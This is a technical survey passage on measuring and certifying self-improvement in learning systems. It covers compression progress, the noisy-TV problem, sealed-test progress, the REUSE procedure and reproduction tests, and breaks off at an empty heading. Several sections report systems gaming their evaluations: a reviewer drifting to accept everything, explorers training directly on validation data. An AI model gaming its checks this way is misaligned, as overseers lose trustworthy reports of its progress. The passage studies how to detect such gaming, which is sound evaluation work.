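Novelty scores describe a system's outputs, and a system that optimizes them can raise them without learning anything. If the system contains a predictive model, an assessor can measure learning directly by how much the model's predictions improve. Since 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that artificial agents should earn a reward for such improvement.

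### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward(t + 1) = C(p_t, h) − C(p_{t+1}, h),

where h is the agent's history up to time t + 1, p_t and p_{t+1} are its compressors before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each needs for that history. Both compressors have to encode the same history, because otherwise the reward would also reflect changes in the data.

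An agent rewarded for compression progress earns reward only from regularities that it doesn't yet know but can learn. The law of gravity, for example, shortened the description of many falling objects at once. The agent soon earns nothing in a dark room, where it can already predict everything, or from watching static, which has no pattern to find. A model that predicts better also compresses better, so researchers usually measure compression progress as the fall in a model's prediction loss from one moment to the next.

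### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction error, on the assumption that a model improves wherever its error is high. This assumption fails on random data, where the error stays high forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that agents rewarded only for prediction error did surprisingly well at many video games. They then put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal learned the maze far more slowly with the television there, though some eventually succeeded. Even a perfect model wouldn't have solved the problem, because its expected loss on a random event equals the event's entropy.

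Schmidhuber's solution in 1991 was to reward improvement instead of error, but Burda, Edwards and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale up in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their alternative, RND, rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. This output depends only on what the agent sees, so the agent stops being rewarded for seeing a familiar picture, even if the picture appears at random.

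Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared these rewards directly in *Curiosity-Critic*, using a grid of 900 cells that each show the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's picture is fixed in half the grid, while in the other half it is replaced by a new random one on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed pictures.

| Reward | Final error on fixed pictures |
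|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent that pursued prediction error learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures. RND also failed when applied to the pictures, because fresh static is always unfamiliar.

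More surprisingly, the reward for improvement did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in measuring improvement from a single sample. The choice of test data probably contributed too, because the reward compares the model's error before and after an update on the same picture it just trained on. An update usually reduces the model's error on that picture, even if the picture is random and will never return, so static can keep producing a small reward.

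Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and subtracts that estimate from the current error. It worked well in this small grid, but they haven't tested it in more complex environments.

### Progress on a sealed test

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, take the measurement away from the agent's own experience altogether. They score the model on a fixed distribution of test data that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. Let E(θ) be the average loss of model θ on this distribution. The progress in round t is

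r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t),

which is negative whenever the model gets worse. Over T rounds, the total is

Σ r_t = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T).

To prove this, we write the sum out as (E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)) + (E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)) + … + (E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)). Every intermediate loss appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the sum reduces to E(θ₀) − E(θ_T). Therefore, no sequence of updates can push the total above the real improvement on the test distribution.

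An assessor who wants only the total could measure the loss twice and skip the rounds in between. Round-by-round scores show when the improvement happened, and the system can also use them as a reward. The theorem guarantees that their sum won't diverge from the real change.

In practice, the assessor can't measure the loss on the whole distribution, so has to use a finite panel of test examples. The following example uses invented losses for five rounds.

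| Round | True loss | Progress | Gains only | Panel loss | Panel progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | | | 4.1 | |
| 1 | 3.2 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| Total | | +1.4 | 1.9 | | +1.6 |

The true progress adds up to 1.4, the drop in loss from 4.0 to 2.6. The panel's losses are all within 0.1 of the true ones, but its total is 0.2 too high because its first loss is 0.1 too high and its last is 0.1 too low.

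This is the worst that can happen. Let Δ be the largest gap between panel loss and true loss for any model the system could reach. The panel's total also depends only on its first and last losses, and each can be wrong by at most Δ, so

panel total ≤ E(θ₀) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ.

The allowance of 2Δ doesn't grow with the number of rounds. It does depend on how many different models the system could reach. If there are N of them, the loss always lies between 0 and R, and the panel contains n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

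Δ ≤ R √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, R was about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models and 95% confidence, a panel of 512 examples gives an allowance of about 0.94. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take about 45,000 examples. Actual deviations are usually smaller than the formula's allowance.

The formula can become useless for a neural network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the panel would need over 5.5 million examples before the formula excluded any error at all. An assessor can avoid this by making sure that nothing about the panel influences the run. Then only the first and last models matter, so N is 2, and 512 examples give an allowance of about 0.6 for a network of any size.

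The theorem also limits what noise can pay. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, then

E(θ) = H(Y|X) + KL(Q‖P_θ).

Here X is the model's input, Y is what it has to predict, Q is the true distribution of Y given X, and P_θ is the model's prediction. H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. The KL divergence can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below this entropy, and total progress is at most E(θ₀) − H(Y|X). On the eight-level static from the earlier television example, the loss starts at 3.2 bits per pixel and can't fall below 3, so total progress is at most 0.2 bits per pixel, however long the model trains.

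### Puzzles mixed with noise

Mittal and Gupta tested the idea on grid puzzles in the style of ARC, a benchmark in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They used 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 families of random grids. A scheduler repeatedly chose which family to train on, favouring those that had earned the most reward. The main versions differed only in their reward, and each ran 20 times for 5,000 training steps.

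| How the training data was chosen | Accuracy | Share of training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM (prediction error on learned features) | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Oracle that skips the noise | 0.391 | 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent half its training on noise, as the earlier experiments would suggest. Sealed-test progress had the best accuracy apart from the oracle, but it beat uniform choice by only 0.011. Even the oracle beat uniform choice by just 0.015, so this setup left little to gain from choosing data well.

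Sealed-test progress also spent 21.9% of training on the random families, only slightly less than the 25% expected from uniform choice, since 8 of the 32 families were random. ICM spent even less on them but ended with lower accuracy, so avoiding noise isn't enough. The comparison also favoured sealed-test progress, because it was the only reward that used feedback from the kind of data used to measure accuracy. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding raw error, but only weak evidence that sealed-test progress guides training much better than uniform choice.

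### How the guarantee fails

The proof requires that losses count against gains, that the test data stay fixed, and that the panel represent the full distribution. Mittal and Gupta deliberately violated each condition.

Counting only gains rewards a model for forgetting something and learning it again. When a model was made to alternate between better and worse states, its gains and losses together summed to −0.07, which correctly showed a slight decline, while its gains alone summed to 1.42. An assessor makes the same mistake by adding up the improvements in a coding agent's changelog when the changelog omits the agent's setbacks.

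Scoring progress on the system's own data led to a much larger error. The local improvements summed to 29 to 30, while progress on the sealed test was 0.72 to 0.74, so the system's own data overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. When the choice of data was most heavily biased, the model got slightly worse on the sealed test. A system can keep moving to new material, improving on it and forgetting the old, and every local improvement still counts towards the total.

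Over a long run, the total reward from Schmidhuber's formula doesn't show how much better the agent has become at any fixed set of tasks. Each reward compares two compressors on the same history, but the history grows between rounds, so the intermediate terms don't cancel when the rewards are added up. The agent can keep earning reward by compressing new data, which suits an agent that is supposed to explore. The prequential estimate of epiplexity has the same limitation, since it also adds up falls in loss on a system's own outputs.

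Memorizing a small panel can reverse the sign of measured progress. When a model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples, its loss on them fell by 2.39, while its loss on fresh data rose by 1.50. The bound of 2Δ still held, but Δ was so large that the bound offered no protection. A system that never sees the panel can also fit it gradually if it receives a score after every attempt, as happens when a pass/fail benchmark guides many rounds of modifications.

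### When the test itself has to change

The loss on a fixed test has a minimum, so the total progress a system can make on it is limited. A system that keeps growing will eventually score zero on every round, and the assessor will then need a harder test.

An assessor can't measure progress by subtracting the loss on one test from the loss on another. Suppose the model in the example above has a loss of 2.6 on the old test and 3.4 on a new one. The difference would look like a decline of 0.8, although the model hasn't changed. An easier new test would produce a false gain. The assessor should score the same model on both tests at the changeover, start a separate total for the new test, and keep running the old one to detect forgetting. If the assessor adds the totals anyway, the allowances for sampling error in each add up too.

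The problem is harder when the evaluator is itself a model that learns. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, present a system that evolves agents together with the evaluators that judge them, such as coders with code reviewers and paper writers with paper reviewers. It works as follows:

1. Freeze one evaluator for a stretch of the search, so that all agents face the same judge.
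2. Meanwhile, evolve challengers and score them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as code patches that passed or failed their tests.
3. At a checkpoint, replace the evaluator only if a challenger has a higher score. Ties go to the current evaluator.
4. After a replacement, delete every past score that depended on the old evaluator.

If each evaluator's estimated score is within η of its true score on the known cases, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than its predecessor. As with 2Δ, the factor of 2 arises because only two measurements can be wrong.

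The paper-writing experiments show why a fixed evaluator can fail. Only half of the human papers in the dataset had been accepted, but a reviewer that never changed eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better papers from worse ones.

In some runs, the check on new evaluators was only partly fixed. A quarter of a challenger's score came from rejecting work that the previous evaluator had accepted, and this part changed each time the evaluator was replaced. In one paper-writing run, a reviewer chosen this way judged 80% of human papers correctly, compared with 84% for a reviewer from before the change. But it accepted papers by people and by AI at similar rates, whereas a reviewer from a fixed-evaluator search had favoured AI papers.

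On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best coder from this system passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search without the evolving reviewer, a difference of only two tasks. The reviewers' judgments can't explain much of this difference, because every promoted reviewer before the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed their tests, and the best coder appeared while these lenient reviewers were in use. Iacob and colleagues found that most accepted changes modified code that the coder and reviewer shared, so the coder may have benefited from work on the reviewer instead.

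The last reviewer was much stricter, accepting 21% of failing patches but only 35% of passing ones. A fixed check can stop evaluators from getting much worse on known cases, but a series of promotions doesn't show that any of the promoted evaluators is good. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known cases limit how far the evaluators can improve, and that errors or biases in those cases can mislead them.

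### What a sealed test misses

Progress on a sealed test can show real growth in capability, but only in skills the test covers. If all the sealed tasks are in Python, a coding agent that learns to write reliable hardware drivers in C may register no progress. This is a serious limitation for open-ended systems, whose most valuable outputs may be ones that nobody thought to test for. Mittal and Gupta state that their theorem doesn't guarantee the test covers everything its users care about.

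The loss can also fall without the model solving anything new. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its average loss is about 1.34 bits. If it learns to give the same answers a probability of 80%, the loss drops to 0.72 bits. When Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence, its loss changed but its accuracy stayed exactly the same in all 20 runs. Better calibration is useful, especially when people rely on the model's stated confidence, but an assessor who wants to know how many tasks a system can do should report accuracy alongside the loss.

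## Deciding which accepted improvements are real when a benchmark is reused

A sealed test is reliable as long as nothing about it influences the run. Most self-improving systems break this condition because they score every proposed change on the same benchmark and keep the changes that score higher. The assessor then has to work out which promotions (accepted changes) in the system's log are real. A promotion is real if it brings a population improvement, meaning a gain over the whole distribution of tasks from which the benchmark is sampled, and false otherwise.

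In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trace falsely accepted improvements to three causes: picking the luckiest of several candidates, testing many times, and designing later candidates from earlier results on the same tasks. They propose a procedure called REUSE that controls all three.

### How false promotions arise

Suppose a coding agent proposes eight changes in each round, none of which affects its true success rate. Each change alters the result on about 100 of 2,000 benchmark tasks, and is as likely to fix a task as to break it. The measured gain of each change then has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the eight gains are independent, the largest averages about 0.7 points, and at least one is positive in more than 99% of rounds. An agent that keeps whatever scores higher will therefore accept a change with no real benefit in almost every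 round.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for this effect on a fresh test set. The best of K candidates overstates its gain by an average of

(1 − h²) σ κ_K,

where σ is the spread of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates, 1.42 for eight). In the example, h² is zero and σ is 0.5 points, which gives 0.7. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that the winner's reported score became more optimistic as the search covered more candidates.

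Errors accumulate over repeated tests even when each round has only one candidate. About one useless change in 20 passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, so about ten would pass in 200 rounds of useless changes.

Adaptation to the benchmark can do much more damage. Suppose the agent tries 100 useless tweaks one at a time, and each affects 10 of the 2,000 tasks, fixing or breaking each with equal probability. About 38 tweaks will show a gain, and the agent combines them into one version. If their effects add up, this version scores about 6 points higher on the benchmark and no higher on new tasks. The gain would almost certainly pass an ordinary significance test, because it is about six standard errors and the test assumes that the candidate's design didn't depend on these tasks. Fresh tasks in every round would prevent this error, but not the other two kinds.

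### Testing one decision at a time

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often small language models accept false improvements when they rewrite their own prompts. The models kept any change that scored higher on 40 reused problems, and the accepted changes were then checked in an audit on 120 others. In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known real gain, but 30–42% of the accepted changes were false. In another, with no large gain available and some randomness in the models' answers, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were false.

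PACE replaces the "keep it if it scores higher" rule with a betting game. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on each task where the old and new versions get different results. A win for the new version multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the change is useless, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. In all five runs of the experiment with the harmful instruction, PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison of wins and losses to edits of an agent's written instructions.

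PACE's guarantee covers each decision separately, so errors can still accumulate over a run. It also requires that the candidate's design didn't depend on the test tasks, which isn't true when an agent learns from earlier scores on them.

### The REUSE procedure

REUSE allows a system to use one test set throughout a run, but restricts what the system learns from it:

1. Before the run, draw n test tasks at random. Keep them separate from the development data, which the system can use freely.
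2. In each round, let the system propose K candidates, and run each of them and the current version on the same n tasks.
3. For each candidate, count the wins n₊ (tasks where it succeeds and the current version fails) and the losses n₋ (the reverse). Ignore ties, and let M = n₊ + n₋.
4. Calculate the chance of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin:

   π = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊).

The paired sign test gives a value π for each candidate, and a small π is evidence that the candidate is really better. The procedure promotes a candidate only if π is at most half of the error budget δ for this comparison. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The other half of the budget is reserved for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The system receives only the decision, not scores or task results.

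The last step makes the guarantee possible because, once the starting system, the development data and the system's random choices are fixed, the next candidates can depend on the test tasks only through the earlier decisions. With eight candidates, each round has nine possible outcomes (no promotion, or one of eight), so there are only 81 possible histories after two rounds. Each history leads to a particular set of candidates, which one could in principle list without looking at the test tasks. The sign test is therefore valid for every candidate on the list, and an error budget that covers the whole list also covers the candidates that actually arise.

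The budget for each comparison in round t, after p promotions, is

δ_{t,p} = α w_t v_p / [C(t−1, p) K^(p+1)], with w_t = 1/[t(t+1)] and v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)].

Here α is the chance of any false promotion in the whole run that the assessor will accept, and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds that led to promotions. There are C(t−1, p)K^p possible histories with p promotions, and the extra factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates. The weights w_t divide the error budget α over rounds, and the weights v_p divide it over promotion counts. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the budgets for all possible comparisons add up to at most α. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a population improvement.

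### The minimum detectable improvement

As the number of possible histories grows, each comparison gets a smaller budget and a candidate needs stronger evidence to pass. For large test sets, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

Δ_min = √(2 d ln(2/δ_{t,p}) / n),

where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the current version get different results.

With eight candidates per round, α = 5% and d = 5%, the budget for one comparison in round 1, δ, is 0.05 × ½ × ½ ÷ 8, or about 0.0016, so ln(2/δ) is 7.15. With 2,000 tasks, Δ_min is √(2 × 0.05 × 7.15 / 2,000), or 1.89 percentage points. By round 100, there are about 80 million possible histories with three promotions, so δ falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and ln(2/δ) rises to 36.2.

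| Stage of the run | Minimum gain, 2,000 tasks | Minimum gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no promotions yet | 1.89 points | 0.85 points |
| Round 10, after one promotion | 2.88 points | 1.29 points |
| Round 100, after three promotions | 4.25 points | 1.90 points |
| Round 100, after ten promotions | undetectable | 2.67 points |

Under the exact sign test, if 100 of the 2,000 tasks have different results, a single test at the 5% level requires at least 59 wins. REUSE requires 67 wins in round 1 and 89 in round 100 after three promotions. After ten promotions, even winning all 100 wouldn't be enough.

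Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of threshold rules, a system that sees only the decisions can eventually force a false promotion unless the threshold rises with the number of earlier promotions. In their proof, much as in the example of the useless tweaks, the system learns from the decisions which tweaks happen to suit the test tasks, then combines them.

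### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting a plot's forest type from features such as elevation and soil. They reduced the task to a yes-or-no question about one forest type. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning pipeline. They ran each rule 30 times with 2,000 test examples and 30 times with 10,000, then checked every promotion on 50,000 held-out examples.

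The table shows false promotions out of all promotions, and the average final gain in accuracy on the held-out examples, in percentage points.

| Promotion rule | False, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 18 of 217 | 4.03 |
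| Modelled on AlphaEvolve | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided equally over 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

The rule modelled on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%. REUSE had none, and its final gain about matched that of the best other rule. But promoting the best candidate each time did just as well in the end, even though nearly a fifth of its promotions were false with 2,000 examples. In this experiment, false promotions mainly made the log misleading and did little lasting harm to the system.

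The experiment also doesn't show that REUSE's protection against adaptation was necessary, because dividing the 5% equally over all 1,600 possible tests also produced no false promotions, even though that method doesn't account for adaptation. Reusing a benchmark often does less harm in practice than the theory allows.

REUSE's advantage over that simpler rule probably owes a lot to how it screens drafts before testing them, which is separate from the error budget. The system could first improve its drafts on 20,000 development examples, and it submitted a draft to the real test only after a clear gain there. In a follow-up with 2,000 test examples, it used the test only about four times per run, so it never had to meet the strict thresholds of round 100. When Sun and colleagues tried a version that used the test in every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and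 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the equal division.

The results also may not generalize, because they come from one classification task, with a small model choosing from a fixed menu of settings. The rules modelled on AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine copy only parts of how those systems search, so we can't infer from their error rates how often the systems themselves accept false improvements. Sixty runs without a false promotion are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5% of runs, the most that REUSE's guarantee allows here.

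### Fresh evidence for every attempt

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system may develop a candidate in any way, but must then freeze it and test it against the current version on fresh data. The k-th test can, for example, be allowed a false-acceptance probability of α/[k(k+1)]. These probabilities sum to α, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most α.

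Because each attempt uses fresh data, the budget doesn't have to cover every possible history. On attempt 100 with 2,000 tasks and d = 5%, the approximation used above gives a minimum gain of about 2.5 points. REUSE with a single candidate would need about 3.7 points after three promotions. But 100 attempts with fresh data require 200,000 tasks.

An easier option is to draw new random samples from a fixed pool, though the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. Wu and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a pool of about 50,000 images. The system accepted the first candidate, which had 3,941 wins and 954 losses in 25,000 draws, and rejected the second, which had 401 wins and 405 losses. On separate held-out images, the first candidate improved accuracy by 12.0 points and the second by 0.04. The procedure worked as intended, but two attempts are too few to estimate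 how often it makes errors. The revised paper treats its earlier, longer training runs as exploratory because their records don't show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a real improvement averaging 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, given at most 512 observations. At the 5% level, it would accept the improvement 28.7% of the time, but on the tenth attempt it would do so only 4.6% of the time. With so little data, no valid test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time on that attempt.

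In simulated runs with real gains of 0.1 or less, the shrinking budget reduced the share of runs with a false promotion from 3.95% to 0.15%. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect, rather than harmful ones. It also reduced the number of real improvements per run from 1.30 to 0.32, and the total gain fell by about three quarters. A system that has to avoid harm could use a rule that tolerates useless changes, but the assessor should then not count every promotion as progress.

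They also prove that if the error budgets add up to a finite total and no attempt can supply more than a fixed amount of statistical evidence, an open-ended system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. A run can therefore stop making certified progress even if real improvements remain. The theorem doesn't predict when progress will stop, and a system can avoid this limit by using larger tests as the run goes on.

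### Limiting what the system can become

REUSE limits what a system learns from the test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) instead restricts which systems it can turn into. The paper measures the capacity of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. A set that can fit any labels can fit noise, so a predictor's good score on those examples is no evidence that it will do well on new ones.

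A self-modifying system provably keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the data distribution, if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a bounded VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because infinitely many simple versions can together fit anything.

The "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change only if the new version stays within a fixed set of predictors of limited capacity and its validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any predictor in the set, and τ is the improvement the assessor requires. The system can reuse the validation data and even see its scores, provided nobody uses those data to choose the set or the thresholds. Each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, so if the error can fall from 30% to 10% at best and τ is 1 percentage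 point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

The bound is too loose for most modern systems. Ignoring constants, ε is about √(K/n) for a set with VC dimension K and n validation examples. With K = 1,000 and n = 10,000, ε is about 32 points, so a change would have to reduce the error by more than twice that, or about 63 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks often generalize far better than such worst-case bounds suggest. The theorem is more useful as a warning that improving validation scores don't guarantee anything if the system can keep expanding what it is able to fit. The rule also fails if the system can rewrite it.

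### Small gains late in a run

The thresholds rise during a run, while the remaining improvements tend to get smaller, as they did in the AutoSOTA logs. With d = 5%, detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 7,200 tasks in round 1 of REUSE and about 36,000 in round 100 after three promotions. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points in round 100 would take about 400,000. A rejection late in a run is therefore weak evidence that a change was useless. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that rewrite the software around a fixed language model, finding that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable improvement can go.

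Strict rules can also slow improvement when the test set is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, two models were tested on a question-classification task. Runs that used paired tests at a fixed 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below runs that kept whatever scored higher. None of the stricter rules reliably beat that simple rule over whole runs. This may be because a version promoted partly by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat, so the simple rule becomes stricter as the run continues.

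An assessor who only needs to know whether the whole run helped can certify more of the gain by comparing the final version directly with the starting one. In the Covertype experiment with 2,000 test examples, the average true gain was 7.02 points. Adding up the guaranteed minimum gains of the individual promotions certified 0.92 points, while a direct comparison certified 3.10. The direct comparison gave the higher figure in all 60 runs.

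Comparing versions on fresh tasks is simpler still. The *Winner's Curse* experiments scored the first and last versions on 64 items not used in selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a gain of a few points.

If the assessor needs to approve changes during the run, the system can combine several small ones on development data and submit them together. Ten changes worth 0.3 points each are much easier to detect as a single gain of 3 points, although a harmful change could go unnoticed among the useful ones.

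## Checking whether a gain can be reproduced, transferred and matched by plain search

A significance test can show that a new version scores higher than the old one, but not why. The new version may contain a better method, or it may only make more attempts at each task or suit one benchmark. An assessor can tell these explanations apart by having a fresh agent rebuild the result from a brief description, giving a simpler search the same budget, and trying the new version with other models and tasks.

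### Reproduction from a short description

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, start from the idea that a good machine-learning strategy is usually a short list of familiar choices, while a fit to the quirks of a validation set takes far more information to describe. Their test uses three separate instances of Claude Opus, a language model:

1. An "explorer" repeatedly trains models and submits them for scoring on a validation set. It sees the scores but not the validation data.
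2. Each time the best score improves, a "compressor" reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh "reproducer" receives this message and the training data, but no validation data, code or logs. It trains a model without any tuning.
4. The experimenters score the reproducer's model on the validation set. The strategy passes if this score is at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms.

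The message plays the role of the model in a two-part code. It limits overfitting because there are only so many possible messages, and each one leads to a model that doesn't otherwise depend on the validation data. If a message has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, there are at most V^(B+1) messages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the models from all of them satisfy

|validation error − true error| ≤ √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ),

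where n is the number of validation examples and each example's error lies between 0 and 1. This is Mittal and Gupta's formula for a test panel, with the number of possible messages in place of the number of models the system could reach.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 50,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, a 32-token message gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it allows for every possible string of tokens, while the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, even if the two match. A match is evidence only that the strategy can be described briefly.

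They tried the method on eight datasets, which covered these tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression profiles, judging the sentiment of sentences, recognizing images (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling text. The explorers found 41 strategies that improved their best score, and 38 of these passed at both message lengths. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short message left out important details.

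For the text-modelling task, they also shortened one message step by step from 64 tokens to 4 and gave each version to five reproducers. The recipe involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Performance held at 16 tokens or more but dropped sharply at 8, when the message no longer included the batch size, the relative width of some layers and a normalization step. In a separate check on six of the datasets, reproducers with an empty message did about as well as the explorer's first attempt.

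### What reproduction can detect

Bertran and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting to see whether the test could catch it. They let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers soon trained directly on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64, so the test had 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

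These cases were easy to detect because the reproducer had no validation data to train on and was told to ignore any part of the strategy that used such data. Overfitting by a few points through repeated scoring is harder to detect, and the explorers that saw only scores didn't overfit enough to test whether reproduction would detect it.

The 5% tolerance is also too loose for small gains. On the sentiment and income tasks, reproducers given an empty message reached accuracies of 91.1% and 79.2%. In similar runs, the explorers' best models reached 94.3% and 81.9%. Both gaps are under 5%, so a reproducer could have passed without learning anything from the message. An assessor should instead subtract the empty-message score from the reproducer's score and check whether the difference accounts for the claimed gain.

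A real discovery can also fail the test if it takes many words to state. The compressor can name a standard optimizer in a couple of tokens because the reproducer can already implement it, but it would have to explain a new algorithm in full. The test is therefore biased against the kind of output open-ended systems are supposed to produce. Longer messages reduce this bias but weaken the guarantee. With the vocabulary above, a margin of 5 points requires about 77,000 validation examples for a 32-token message and about 2.3 million for a 1,000-token message. When a short message fails, the assessor can try a longer one and score the result on fresh data before rejecting the gain.

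The guarantee also fails if the language model was trained on the validation data, because that data can then influence the result without passing through the message. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but say that datasets collected after the model's training would provide a better check.

### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each submitted model beat the previous best on the validation set. Like REUSE, this limits the number of ways the test data can influence the search.

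The model at the j-th improvement depends on the validation set only through the timing of the improvements so far. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most T submissions there are C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories, the number of ways to choose when the other j − 1 occurred. The margin of error is

ε_j = √( ln(2 C(T − 1, j − 1) / δ_j) / 2n ),

where δ_j is the part of the error budget assigned to the j-th improvement. With 50 submissions, at most 7 improvements, 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories, and the margin is 4.7 points. The margins hold for all the improvements at once, provided the assessor sets both limits before the run. Unlike the bound for short messages, they apply to the explorer's own models.

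For the five classification tasks, a sharper formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, explorers restricted to one-bit feedback did at least as well on held-out data as those that received full scores.

The procedure still counts any higher score as an improvement, so it can promote a model that isn't better. With margins of 2.4 and 4.7 points, the seventh model's validation score must exceed the first model's by more than 7.1 points to confirm progress, because only then do their intervals not overlap.

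### Giving a simpler search the same budget

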